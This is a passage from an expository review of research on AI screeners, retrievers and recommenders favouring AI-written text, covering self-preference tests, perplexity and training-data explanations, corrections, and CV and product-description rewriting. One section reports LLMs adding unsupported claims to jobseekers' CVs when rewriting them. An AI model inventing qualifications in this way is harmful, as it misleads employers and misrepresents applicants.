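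Xu and colleagues measure bias as the rate at which a model picks its own summary minus the rate at which it picks the alternative. With two options, a gap of 82% means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time. Pagan and colleagues quote the gap as if it were the share of the time that models favour their own CVs. After controls for quality, the gap was 67% to 82% for the larger models, or 83% to 91% of choices. The version published in October 2025 gave 68% to 92%. Small models showed much less bias, and the smallest, with a billion parameters, showed none.

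One control was a regression that adjusted for length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the CV. For the other, eighteen people compared a sample of the summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models tested this way still tended to pick their own summary when people thought the jobseeker's was better.

Neither control fully accounts for differences in information. The models read the whole CV, so they could mention a degree or a language that the jobseeker's summary left out. In one published example, the jobseeker mostly describes a friendly attitude and problem-solving skills, while GPT-4o's version lists a degree, two languages and several previous jobs. A screener that sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer GPT-4o's.

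In a follow-up test, the models only polished the existing summaries and were told to add nothing. By Xu and colleagues' formula, GPT-4o's gap fell from 82% to 49%, and LLaMA 3.3's from 79% to 69%. Extra information may therefore explain a good part of GPT-4o's original preference, but a substantial preference for the AI wording remains.

None of this shows that the models favoured their own wording in particular, because no screener compared another model's summary with a person's. GPT-4o might have picked DeepSeek's summaries over the jobseekers' just as often as it picked its own.

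The hiring simulation has the same gap, because its pool contained no text from a third source. For each of 24 occupations, Xu and colleagues ran 30 rounds with five candidates, each of whom appeared twice, once with their own summary and once with the screener's. The screener shortlisted four of the ten entries, so an unbiased one would pick two of each kind on average. The shortlisting advantage of 23% to 60% comes from this simulation and was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. If 60% means that the AI-written versions were shortlisted 60% more often, they took about 2.5 of the four places. If it means a gap of 60 percentage points between the two selection rates, as in the paired tests, they took about 3.5. Under either reading, the simulation supports advising candidates to use AI, but not advising them to choose the employer's model over another.

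### When models judge each other's CVs

Xu and colleagues also had three models compare their own summaries with each other's, which is a closer test for a premium. The table gives the gap in favour of the selector's own text, in percentage points. The figures in the adjusted columns come from applying the study's formula to its regression results.

| Selector | Rival writer | Raw | Adjusted for quality | Polished summaries, adjusted |
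|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA 3.3 | +69 | +16 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | +28 | +12 | +23 |
| GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3 | +45 | +5 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 | −21 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | GPT-4o | +2 | −3 | +33 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | +2 | +6 |
| Average | | +16 | +2 | +4 |

If all three models liked DeepSeek's writing best, DeepSeek would seem to favour itself and GPT-4o a rival. Each pair of models is compared twice, with each model as the selector once, so averaging should cancel out these shared preferences. After adjustment, a gap of 2 to 4 points remains, and a 4-point gap means a split of 52 to 48.

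The raw average of 16 points is harder to interpret. LLaMA 3.3 barely distinguished between the summaries, perhaps because it often chose by position. If so, its near-zero scores could not offset the other two models' tendency to reject its summaries, and the average would overstate favouritism. The adjustment could understate favouritism because it removes differences in style, which may be why a model prefers its own text.

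DeepSeek-V3 favoured itself in every comparison, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own in all three columns. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), the university's summary of the study, describes the bias between models as smaller and less consistent than the bias against human-written CVs. This is fairer than the paper's abstract, which says that models consistently prefer their own CVs to those of other models.

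Pagan and colleagues had nine models score cover letters from eleven AI writers, including themselves, for the same candidates and jobs on a scale from 1 to 10. When the selectors also saw the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above its average for all writers, the largest self-preference of the nine. But the nine selectors together also rated its letters 0.10 above average, so its preference exceeded the group's by roughly 0.12 points. The equivalent figure was about 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its own letters almost exactly at its average. These models are newer than those in the product test, and their extra preference for their own text is still small. The study had no human-written letters, so it can't show whether the shared preference for AI text has shrunk.

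### Favouring an answer or favouring its author

Much of the research on self-preference concerns models that grade answers to questions, where a model's beliefs can again be mistaken for self-preference. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably rate its own answer of "Sydney" above a rival's "Canberra", but it would do the same for anyone else's "Sydney".

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to address this problem. They measured how strongly a judge favoured its own wrong or inferior answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference. In 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, this test left only 10.4% of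 the self-preference that the original methods would have reported.

The remaining effect varies across models and tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less than other models' inferior summaries. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier work often looked for it in the wrong models.

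Several newer studies compare a judge with other judges on the same answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own higher than outside judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, subtracts both human preferences and those of six unrelated judges, and still finds excess preference in most pairs of related judges and writers. This method accounts for answers that all judges consider better, but not for the Sydney problem. A judge with an unusual medical opinion will rate an answer that states it higher than outside judges do, and that answer is often its own.

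Summaries leave less room for such opinions. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-OSS-120b scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the score that three other judges gave them. The study tested only this model on its own text and could have missed a small effect. Its result and the product test's are consistent with the idea that models favour their own text more when it carries their opinions than when it only rewords given facts.

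### Does a model recognise its own text?

A model can favour its own text without recognising it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-preference as favouring one's own outputs and self-recognition as telling them apart from others', and point out that a model can have either without the other. They found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) objects that this is only a correlation. A model may write in a style it rates highly and reward that style wherever it appears.

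*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) finds a closer link between self-recognition and self-preference. Judges showed more self-preference toward outputs that they identified as their own, most clearly on coding tasks. But judges may identify outputs as their own because they like them. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models asked to find their own answers relied mainly on quality, so they tended to pick the good ones.

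Experiments with labels separate the two more cleanly. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, models that were told they were a different model favoured the assigned identity over their true one, which recognition of their own prose can't explain. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, however, revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the judges' self-preference by about 8%. If screeners behave like these judges, an employer would therefore gain little by hiding the names of the tools that applicants used.

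### Could producers split by vendor?

Selectors would split by vendor only if each rewarded its own vendor's text more than the writing that all selectors like. Effects within a vendor's family of models may be larger than those for a single model. Żatuchin reports that Awuni, Achenie and colleagues found a lift of 3.4 to 8.4 points for text from a judge's own family in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), although no judge scored its own output. In a clinical study, Philipp and colleagues found lifts of 6.6 and 11.5 points within the GPT and Gemma families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge marked its family's smaller model down by 2.8.

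AI search engines also seem to share most of their preferences. Wu and colleagues, whose work Żatuchin also summarises, inferred the rules that Gemini, GPT and Claude use to choose web content, and found that the engines had 79% to 84% of them in common. A publisher who optimises for one engine is therefore mostly optimising for all three.

The premium could still matter more as AI writing spreads, because once every applicant uses AI, any advantage from using it depends on the choice of model. If text from the screener's own model then wins 52% of otherwise even contests, its selection advantage *w* is 1.08, compared with 8.1 for GPT-4's product descriptions over the sellers' own. Even this small advantage would give applicants a reason to use the employer's model, if they knew which one it was and it did favour its own text. In Xu and colleagues' test with GPT-4o as the screener, applicants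 would have done better with DeepSeek than with GPT-4o.

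## Where the preference comes from and whether it can be removed

Models seem to prefer their own text only slightly more than other AI text, so the main question is why selectors share a preference for AI text. They may favor it because it is statistically predictable and therefore familiar. They may also have learned from training data to associate relevance with features that AI text shares. Or AI text may be clearer or answer the query better, in which case there is less to correct.

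Most of the evidence on causes concerns dense retrievers, which find documents for a search system by comparing learned numerical representations of texts. Researchers can retrain these models cheaply and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with a commercial chatbot. Dai and colleagues discovered the preference in retrievers in 2023–24 by having LLMs rewrite human passages and mixing the two versions in one collection. The retrievers ranked the rewrites higher although the meaning was much the same, a preference the researchers called source bias. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced the result but noted that all the retrievers involved had been trained on the same dataset, MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. The bias might therefore come from that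 dataset and not from retrievers as such.

### Familiarity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If the *n* words get probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a text begins "The kettle" and continues "boils water quickly", and a model gives those three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 4.6, as if the model had been choosing among four or five equally likely words each time. If the text instead continues "grumbles towards tea", with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02, the perplexity is 46.

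AI text has low perplexity because generators pick words to which a model assigns high probability, and their usual settings avoid rare ones. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured perplexity with Qwen3-8B, a model that had written none of the passages. Llama 2's rewrites had lower perplexity than the human originals in all 12 collections, averaging 11.1 against 15.0 on MS MARCO and 17.8 against 31.1 on a set of answers to financial questions.

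Retrievers may score predictable text as more relevant because they start out as language models. Developers first train a network to guess missing words, then to match queries with passages. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Perplexity Trap* that, under simplifying assumptions, the two objectives push a passage's representation in the same direction, so making a passage easier to predict also raises its relevance score. An LLM judge might likewise rate predictable text as better, and the paper cites several studies that found this tendency.

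The main experiment varied how predictable a text was while keeping its meaning nearly constant. Llama 2 rewrote documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At lower temperatures, average perplexity fell and the average relevance score from ANCE, a widely used retriever, rose. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was below −0.8 in all three datasets. Something that changes with temperature evidently affects the scores, but it may not be perplexity, since low-temperature text could also be plainer or better organised.

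Wang and colleagues also estimated the causal effect of perplexity with instrumental variables, a statistical method for isolating one influence from others. Their instrument was whether a human or an AI wrote the document. The estimated effect was negative, as the theory predicts, in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and significantly so in 10. However, the method assumes that AI rewriting changes a document's score only by changing its perplexity. With authorship as the only instrument, the estimate amounts to

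(average AI score − average human score) / (average AI perplexity − average human perplexity).

Any retriever that favours AI text will therefore appear to reward low perplexity, whatever its real reason.

Xion and Nejdl tested the link more directly. For each query, they compared a human passage with its AI rewrite to check whether the version with lower perplexity, meaning it was more predictable to the retriever, also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the scores, the two should agree well over half the time. Agreement stayed close to 50% or below it. It was 46.1% on a set of scientific claims for Contriever, a retriever that favoured AI text after training on MS MARCO. The measurement may be noisy, because it relied on a standard word-predicting component attached to a network that had since changed. But noise would pull agreement toward 50%, so it is unlikely to be hiding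 a strong link. Low perplexity is a reliable mark of AI text, but the evidence that retrievers respond to perplexity itself is weak.

### A shortcut in the training data

To train a dense retriever, developers give it many queries, each with a relevant passage and some other passages called negatives. The retriever turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and scores a passage by multiplying its vector by the query's, number by number, and adding the results. Training adjusts the retriever so that the relevant passage scores higher and the negatives score lower.

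Nothing in this procedure forces the retriever to rely on meaning. If the relevant passages also tend to be smoother prose, smoothness helps to pick them out. Huang and colleagues show that for an ideal retriever, the score of a passage with meaning *m* and surface features *a*, given a query *q*, is

score = log [*P*⁺(*m* | *q*) / *P*⁻(*m* | *q*)] + log [*P*⁺(*a* | *q*, *m*) / *P*⁻(*a* | *q*, *m*)],

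plus a constant for each query. *P*⁺ is a probability among relevant passages and *P*⁻ a probability among negatives. The first term rewards the right meaning. The second rewards surface features, and it disappears only if they are equally common on both sides. Suppose that, among passages with the same meaning, 60% of the relevant ones are smooth but only 40% of the negatives. A smooth passage then gains log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and a rough one loses 0.41. An LLM that smooths a rough passage raises its score by 0.81 without changing what it says.

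In MS MARCO, relevant passages have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer, more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. Huang and colleagues suggest that relevant passages often come from edited sources, while the rest of the collection is more mixed.

The differences in perplexity are modest. Relevant passages are about 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others, and AI rewrites are about 0.27 lower than human originals. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, the correlation between perplexity and a retriever's score never exceeded 0.033 in size, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Even a tiny bonus can determine which of two versions of the same passage ranks higher, but perplexity is unlikely to be the whole shortcut. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared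 the passages' vectors. On most datasets, the average shift from a human passage to its AI rewrite pointed partly in the same direction as the average shift from a negative to a relevant passage. This comparison captures surface features that nobody has listed, but it doesn't identify them.

### When the preference appears

If training data causes the preference, retrievers should have no consistent preference before training on relevance labels and should have one afterwards. Both 2026 studies tested this.

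Huang and colleagues ran 13 retrievers on 14 datasets in which each human passage had an AI counterpart. They measured the AI share of the top five results, giving more weight to higher positions. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on average in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, although not every difference was statistically significant. The split was about 55% AI to 45% human, a selection advantage *w* of roughly 1.2. General-purpose models and those trained without labels showed no common pattern.

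The AI passages were usually shorter than the originals, and retrievers tend to favour short texts. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with AI versions longer than the originals, the average gap between the two shares fell from about 10 points to about 5. The AI versions still led in 64 of the 70 combinations. A different model wrote the longer versions, so length may not explain the whole drop.

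Three retrievers that had not been trained on relevance labels favoured AI text in 16 of 42 combinations of retriever and dataset. After training on MS MARCO, they favoured it in 38 of the 42.

Xion and Nejdl tested four retrievers after more kinds of training but on only two test sets: SciFact, which matches scientific claims with abstracts, and NQ320K, which matches questions with Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often the right human passage came first minus how often the right AI passage did, as a percentage of the average of the two rates. Negative numbers mean that AI text came first more often, and the scale runs from −200 to +200. In the last two columns, the retrievers were trained on the same dataset they were tested on, either the original or a version rewritten by Llama 2.

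| Test set | Retriever | Before labelled training | After MS MARCO | After human-written version | After AI-rewritten version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | E5 | −117 | −38 | −10 | −17 |
| SciFact | Contriever | +20 | −25 | −17 | −57 |
| SciFact | AugTriever TQGen+ | −11 | −76 | +17 | −25 |
| SciFact | AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8 | −71 | −10 | −55 |
| NQ320K | E5 | +51 | −17 | +44 | −6 |
| NQ320K | Contriever | +18 | −23 | +96 | −50 |
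| NQ320K | AugTriever TQGen+ | −96 | +7 | +46 | +16 |
| NQ320K | AugTriever Hybrid-All | −91 | −5 | +33 | −4 |

Training on MS MARCO shifted rankings away from AI text in three of the paper's eight cases, although its abstract says the training consistently shifts them toward it. The same happened in eight of the 42 cases in Huang and colleagues' experiment. In all eleven, the retriever had favoured AI text before the training. MS MARCO training seems to move retrievers toward a moderate preference for AI text, whether their initial preference was weaker or stronger than that, which weakens the idea that the preference is built into language models.

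Some of the large numbers come from very few queries. After MS MARCO training, AugTriever TQGen+ ranked a correct passage first for fewer than one in ten SciFact queries, so its −76 is based on 20 queries where that passage was AI-written and 9 where it was human-written. Contriever provides better evidence because it still worked well. On SciFact, its top result was the correct AI passage for 31% of queries and the correct human passage for 24%, a ratio of 1.3, close to the advantage that Huang and colleagues found.

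The last two columns give the strongest support for training data as a cause. Only the wording of the training passages changed, not their meaning or the queries. In all eight cases, training on the AI-rewritten version produced a result more favourable to AI text than training on the human version. For Contriever on NQ320K, the difference was 146 points.

The shortcut has a harder time explaining the results for the human-written version of NQ320K. All four retrievers trained on it favoured human text, yet Huang and colleagues found that relevant passages had lower perplexity than other passages in every dataset where they could compare them, including one drawn from the same questions. Retrievers may learn to favour the style of the passages they train on. That would explain both NQ320K columns but not the MS MARCO results, since MS MARCO's passages are also human-written. Both mechanisms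 probably operate, and their balance depends on the dataset. Xion and Nejdl leave open why some human-written collections push retrievers toward AI text and others don't.

### Whether AI text is simply better

The preference for AI rewrites reversed when retrievers were trained on NQ320K instead of MS MARCO. If retrievers favoured the rewrites because relevance training had taught them to recognise clearer answers, the preference should have survived the change of training set. Wang and colleagues do acknowledge that readers may benefit from the rewrites' greater coherence.

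People also saw little difference between the versions in a related test. For *Source Echo Chamber*, the first version of the recommender study described earlier, Zhou, Dai et al. (2024) asked colleagues which of two product descriptions would make them more inclined to buy. The raters had no preference for 70% to 86% of the pairs, depending on the product category, while recommender systems generally ranked the AI versions higher. With three raters and 50 items per category, the test could have missed a small improvement in quality.

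Quality and the shortcut are also hard to separate completely. When polished prose took effort, it was probably a weak sign of a careful source, and a retriever that used it would have made fewer mistakes. LLMs can now produce polished prose with almost no effort, so polish is no longer good evidence of a careful source. Wang and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

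These findings don't explain why LLM selectors favour AI text. Their preference for GPT-4's product descriptions (*w* = 8.1) was far larger than any found in retrievers, and nobody has retrained the LLMs on different data to find the cause.

### Correcting retrievers

Wang and colleagues propose a correction that follows from their perplexity theory:

corrected score = original score − *β* × perplexity,

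where *β* is the estimated effect of perplexity on the score. Because *β* is usually negative, the correction gives extra points to surprising text. It needs only 128 human passages with AI rewrites to estimate *β*, and no retraining.

The results were uneven. On a web search test, the preference of a BERT-based retriever went from −24 to +6 on the same scale as in the table, but ANCE's went from −21 to +35, so it ended up favouring human text more strongly than it had favoured AI text. On a biomedical test, all six retrievers still favoured AI text after the correction. On a test of scientific papers, most had been nearly neutral, but four ended up favouring human text by 23 to 32 points. Accuracy usually fell by less than two points out of 100, though the BERT-based retriever's fell by almost eight on the biomedical test. One would expect such uneven results if perplexity only correlates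 with the real cause. The formula also raises the score of any surprising text, including garbled text.

Changing the training data addresses the shortcut itself. Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with different negatives. In one version, the negatives were passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so both sides of each comparison came from the same pool of polished passages. On average, the human share of the top results was only 2.3 points below the AI share. The gap was 9.7 points when the training added negatives from the wider collection, and 10.9 points with those negatives alone.

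The average of 2.3 points overstates the success, because some datasets now showed a preference for human text, which offset the preference for AI text on others. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, fell from about 10 points to 5. Accuracy also fell, from 0.493 with the standard mix of negatives to 0.475, on a scale from 0 to 1. Passages relevant to other queries are usually off-topic and easy to reject, so the retriever trained on fewer difficult choices. This easier training, as well as the more even style, may have affected the preference.

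A third method edits the passage vectors without changing the training. Huang and colleagues estimated the average direction from human passages to AI rewrites and removed that component from every passage vector. If *v* is the original vector and *n* is that direction scaled to length 1, the new vector is *v* − (*v* · *n*)*n*. Depending on the retriever, 13% to 68% of the average preference remained. In a direct comparison over 25 combinations of retriever and dataset, 51% of the original preference remained with this method, compared with 65% with the perplexity correction. Editing the vectors also reduced the preference in 23 of 25 combinations when a newer model, Qwen3-32B, had written the AI passages.

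### Correcting recommenders that keep learning

A recommender that retrains on its users' clicks needs a correction that keeps working as AI items enter its training data. Zhou and colleagues had an LLM rewrite every item, whoever had written the original, and trained the recommender to give both versions the same score. Their training objective was

total loss = ranking loss + *α* × item penalty + *β* × history penalty.

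The item penalty is the absolute difference between the scores of an item and its rewrite. The history penalty mainly does the same for a user's past items. The developer chooses the weights *α* and *β*. The method treats every item alike, so nobody has to work out which ones are AI-made.

After ten rounds of simulated clicks and retraining, the four uncorrected recommenders had preferences of −107 to −128 on the scale used for retrievers. With the correction, the average size of the preference over the loop was between 6 and 22. Most of the reduction came from the item penalty. Without it, the size of the preference rose above 120 in three of the four systems. A small penalty wasn't enough in one product category, where the preference stayed near 100 until *α* reached 1, then fell to about 11. Ranking accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +4.3 points and improved in eight of twelve cases,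 perhaps because the rewrites trained the recommenders to distinguish similar items.

This is the most successful of the corrections, and it worked in a loop where earlier methods had failed. But both the training and the test used LLM rewrites of human descriptions, so a recommender might still favour descriptions that an LLM wrote from scratch. The experiments on retrievers have the same limitation.

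### Correcting LLM screeners

An employer who uses a commercial LLM to screen CVs usually can't retrain it or edit its vectors. Xu and colleagues tested two remedies that require neither. Both are based on the idea that a model favours its own text partly because it recognises the text as its own.

For the first, they told the screener not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written a CV, and to judge only the content. For the second, they combined the screener's vote with those of two small LLaMA models that had shown little or no preference for their own text. The table shows how much each screener favoured its own summary over the jobseeker's, in percentage points.

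| Screener | Original gap | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Telling a model to focus on content is easy, but GPT-4o still chose its own summary about 80% of the time after being told to. The instruction reduced the preference somewhat, but that doesn't show that the model preferred its own writing because it recognized it. The instruction could also have made the model pay less attention to style in general.

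Voting reduced the gap more, but possibly because it made the choices more random. If the two small models chose at random, they would agree half the time and outvote the screener, making the result a coin toss. The other half of the time, they would split their votes and the screener would decide. This would halve any gap, taking GPT-4o's from 82 points to 41, but it would also halve the screener's ability to pick out the better candidate. The measured gap was lower, at 30 points, so the small models may have contributed more than noise, but random voting could account for most of the improvement. An employer should check that the panel still recognises strong applicants before adopting it.

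### What a correction leaves in place

Only a selector's operator can apply these remedies, and it may not want to. A search company might decide that AI rewrites serve its readers well. Wang and colleagues make the strength of their correction adjustable because fairness to human writers can conflict with quality for readers. Employers have a clearer motive to correct the preference, but they rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Xu and colleagues suggest that outside audits of hiring software should measure self-preference. Such audits would need repeating because each new model or training set can change the preference.

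Even a perfect correction wouldn't make human work cheaper to produce. In the earlier example of a flooded market, human articles get 10% of the exposure from a neutral selector. If AI articles have a selection advantage of 1.2, as in the retriever tests, the human share is 8.5%, so removing the preference would help human writers very little. With an advantage of 8.1, as for GPT-4's product descriptions, the human share is 1.4%, and removing the preference would raise it about sevenfold, to 10%.

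## How producers adapt to AI selectors

Until an operator corrects a selector's preferences, producers can benefit from them by changing what they submit. Researchers studied this behaviour long before chatbots, under the name strategic classification. People learn or guess how a decision rule works, then change the features it evaluates. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of college applicants who retake the SAT or enrol in easier classes to raise their grades.

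*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) sets out the usual model. A person with features *x* picks the change *a* that maximises

*f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*),

which is the benefit of the decision that follows minus the cost of making the change.

Suppose a screener scores CVs from 0 to 100 and shortlists everyone who reaches 70. A chatbot adds 10 points to any CV and costs less than an interview is worth. If applicants know all this, only those who score between 60 and 70 will use it, because those above 70 don't need it and those below 60 can't reach the cutoff. Real applicants seldom know their score or the cutoff, and using a chatbot takes little effort, so almost everyone has a reason to try. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the classic model, in which people change their features only if it gets them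 the result they want.

Some of the changes producers make to suit AI selectors are real improvements. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes changes that make someone better qualified from changes that only affect the decision. An accountant who takes a course in tax law becomes better qualified, but if she changes "did the books" to "managed financial reporting" on her résumé, she only affects the decision. A clearer product description falls between the two, since it may also help the buyer.

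Strategic classification describes how individuals respond to a rule. Performative prediction describes what their responses do to the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from the fact that a model in use changes the data it meets. If θ stands for the model's settings, the data come from a distribution *D*(θ) that depends on them. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

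θ* = argmin over θ of the expected loss of θ on data from *D*(θ*).

Retraining a model after people adapt to it may only postpone the problem because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, people respond to the new model too. This continues until the system reaches a point where retraining would return the same model.

In the example, suppose the employer chose 70 because applicants above it tended to be qualified. Once every CV has gained 10 points, the right cutoff is 80. Applicants keep using the chatbot, so the cutoff stays at 80 when the employer refits it. The employer now shortlists the same people as before chatbots existed, except that each of them has had to use one. An accountant who writes her own CV and scores 75 used to get an interview but no longer does.

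This result holds only if the chatbot helps everyone equally. If it helps some people more than others, the order of applicants also changes, and the employer may shortlist different people. The effect of producers' adaptation on a market therefore depends on how much producers gain from rewriting, how evenly those gains are spread, and whether rewriting makes their texts alike.

### One seller rewrites

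*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured what one seller gains by adapting alone. The simulated shop had eight categories, such as staplers and toothpaste, with eight real Amazon listings in each. Three AI models acted as buyers. Each first made 200 purchases per category, with the products in a new order each time.

The researchers then picked one product at random from those that had sold. They gave an AI seller agent a picture of the page, the product's features and every competitor's market share, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the buyer. They told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. The buyers then repeated the 200 purchases with the products in the same orders, so only the description had changed.

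| AI buyer | Average change in market share, in points | Categories with a significant gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | iPhone covers +9.0, toilet paper +15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 | mousepads +21.8, office lamps +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 | iPhone covers +23.6, toothpaste +9.0 |

The gain for Claude Sonnet 4 was 2.69 percentage points, which MediaCat UK mistakenly reported as a 2.69% average for the whole study. A gain of that size would raise a product's share of sales from 10% to 12.69%, so it would sell about a quarter more.

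The rewrite made no statistically significant difference in the other 18 of the 24 combinations of buyer and category. If the averages give each category equal weight, the six large gains make up about 90% of the total gain. A seller who tries this should usually expect little or no benefit, and occasionally a very large one. Some of the 18 may have had small gains that went undetected, since 200 purchases are too few to reliably detect a change of two or three points.

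The experiment doesn't show that the buyers prefer AI prose, because the seller agent had sales figures, and a human copywriter with the same figures might have done as well. Other details on the page also affect what buyers choose. In a separate experiment, adding a tenth of a star to a product's rating raised its chance of selection from 10% to between 15% and 20%, depending on the buyer. That increase is at least as large as the average gain from a rewrite.

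In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, only one seller in each category rewrote anything. Market shares add up to 100%, so if all eight sellers rewrote, their average gain in market share would be zero, though some might still win at others' expense. Allouah and colleagues did not test rewriting by several sellers, but they expect it could make the effects either larger or smaller.

A seller's gain may also be short-lived. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales in the simulated shop shifted substantially between products, and the model went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top. Sellers can realistically treat the selector as fixed only until the vendor's next update, and may then have to adapt again.

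### Applicants rewrite for the same job

A job applicant doesn't need sales data to adapt, because the job posting describes what the employer wants. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, simulated the effects of applicants tailoring their CVs to postings. The study used real CVs and postings from before ChatGPT, in eight occupations. Three open-weight models rewrote the CVs in ten successive steps, under four prompting strategies. The selector scored each CV by its similarity to the posting, as many simple screening tools do.

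Rewriting made each CV a better match for the posting and made competing CVs more alike. One round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Choosing five candidates at random would replace 3.75 of the original top five on average, because 15 of the 20 candidates come from outside that group. One round of rewriting therefore changed the shortlist at least two thirds as much as random selection would.

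A change in how candidates rank after a model rewrites their CVs needn't be a loss if the original ranking was poor. A similarity score doesn't measure ability, and some good candidates may have undersold themselves in their original CVs. But the rewrites also added claims. Pappalardo checked every rewritten sentence against the original CV and found that between 37% and 74% had no support there.

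Unsupported material can still be true. A real applicant might have the skill that the model added but have forgotten to mention it, and the models in the simulation had no applicant to ask. Even so, replacing or removing the unsupported material undid nearly all of the improvement in match and nearly all of the increased similarity between CVs.

It didn't restore the ranking. More than a third of the original top five still lost their places, so an employer that checked every claim would still get a different shortlist. One likely reason is that the leading candidates have close scores, so a small change in wording can reorder them. This can happen even if the selector doesn't prefer AI-written text. Where an LLM does the screening, any self-preference like that measured by Xu and colleagues would add to the effect.

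Cohen and colleagues tested how evenly AI rewriting of CVs helps job candidates. They had eight models improve 100 CVs, 50 from people in the right occupation for a job and 50 from people in other occupations. They told the models not to add facts and didn't mention a particular job. An open-source screening tool then scored the results. For a product manager's job at the delivery company DoorDash, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 raised the unqualified candidates' scores to the level of qualified candidates who had not used AI. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B made little difference on average. Even with a good model, some CVs scored lower after the rewrite.

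A second rewrite by the same LLM changed little because the first had already given the CV a conventional structure and standard wording. In their mathematical model, Cohen and colleagues divide a CV into facts and style. They assume that an LLM keeps the facts and replaces the style with one drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on the LLM. An employer can then infer from the style which LLM the candidate used, but nothing else about the candidate.

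The newer, more expensive models also made the CVs more similar to one another without being told to match a posting, so some convergence seems to come from shared defaults for what a CV should look like. But the researchers checked only a sample of the rewrites for invented facts, so some of the added similarity may come from invented facts, as in Pappalardo's study.

### Twenty rounds of copying the winners

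Producers who have neither sales figures nor a job posting can still copy what succeeds. Gao and colleagues simulated this in CHASE, the 20-round experiment described in the opening section, in which losing documents are rewritten toward the features that distinguish the winners. To limit self-preference, they used models from different companies. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote them and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged their quality. The ranking was a reasonable stand-in for visibility, because when the ranker wrote an answer from the documents, a cited document had outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time.

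The table compares the start with the end. The link to quality is the rank correlation between how closely a document resembles the winners and the judge's rating of its quality. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between documents competing for the same query, with a maximum of 1.

| Domain | Link to quality | Similarity of texts | Average quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 0.731 → 0.720 | 3.51 → 3.62 |
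| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 0.334 → 0.348 | 2.27 → 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 0.406 → 0.419 | 3.02 → 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 0.513 → 0.517 | 2.91 → 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 0.517 → 0.524 | 2.20 → 2.19 |
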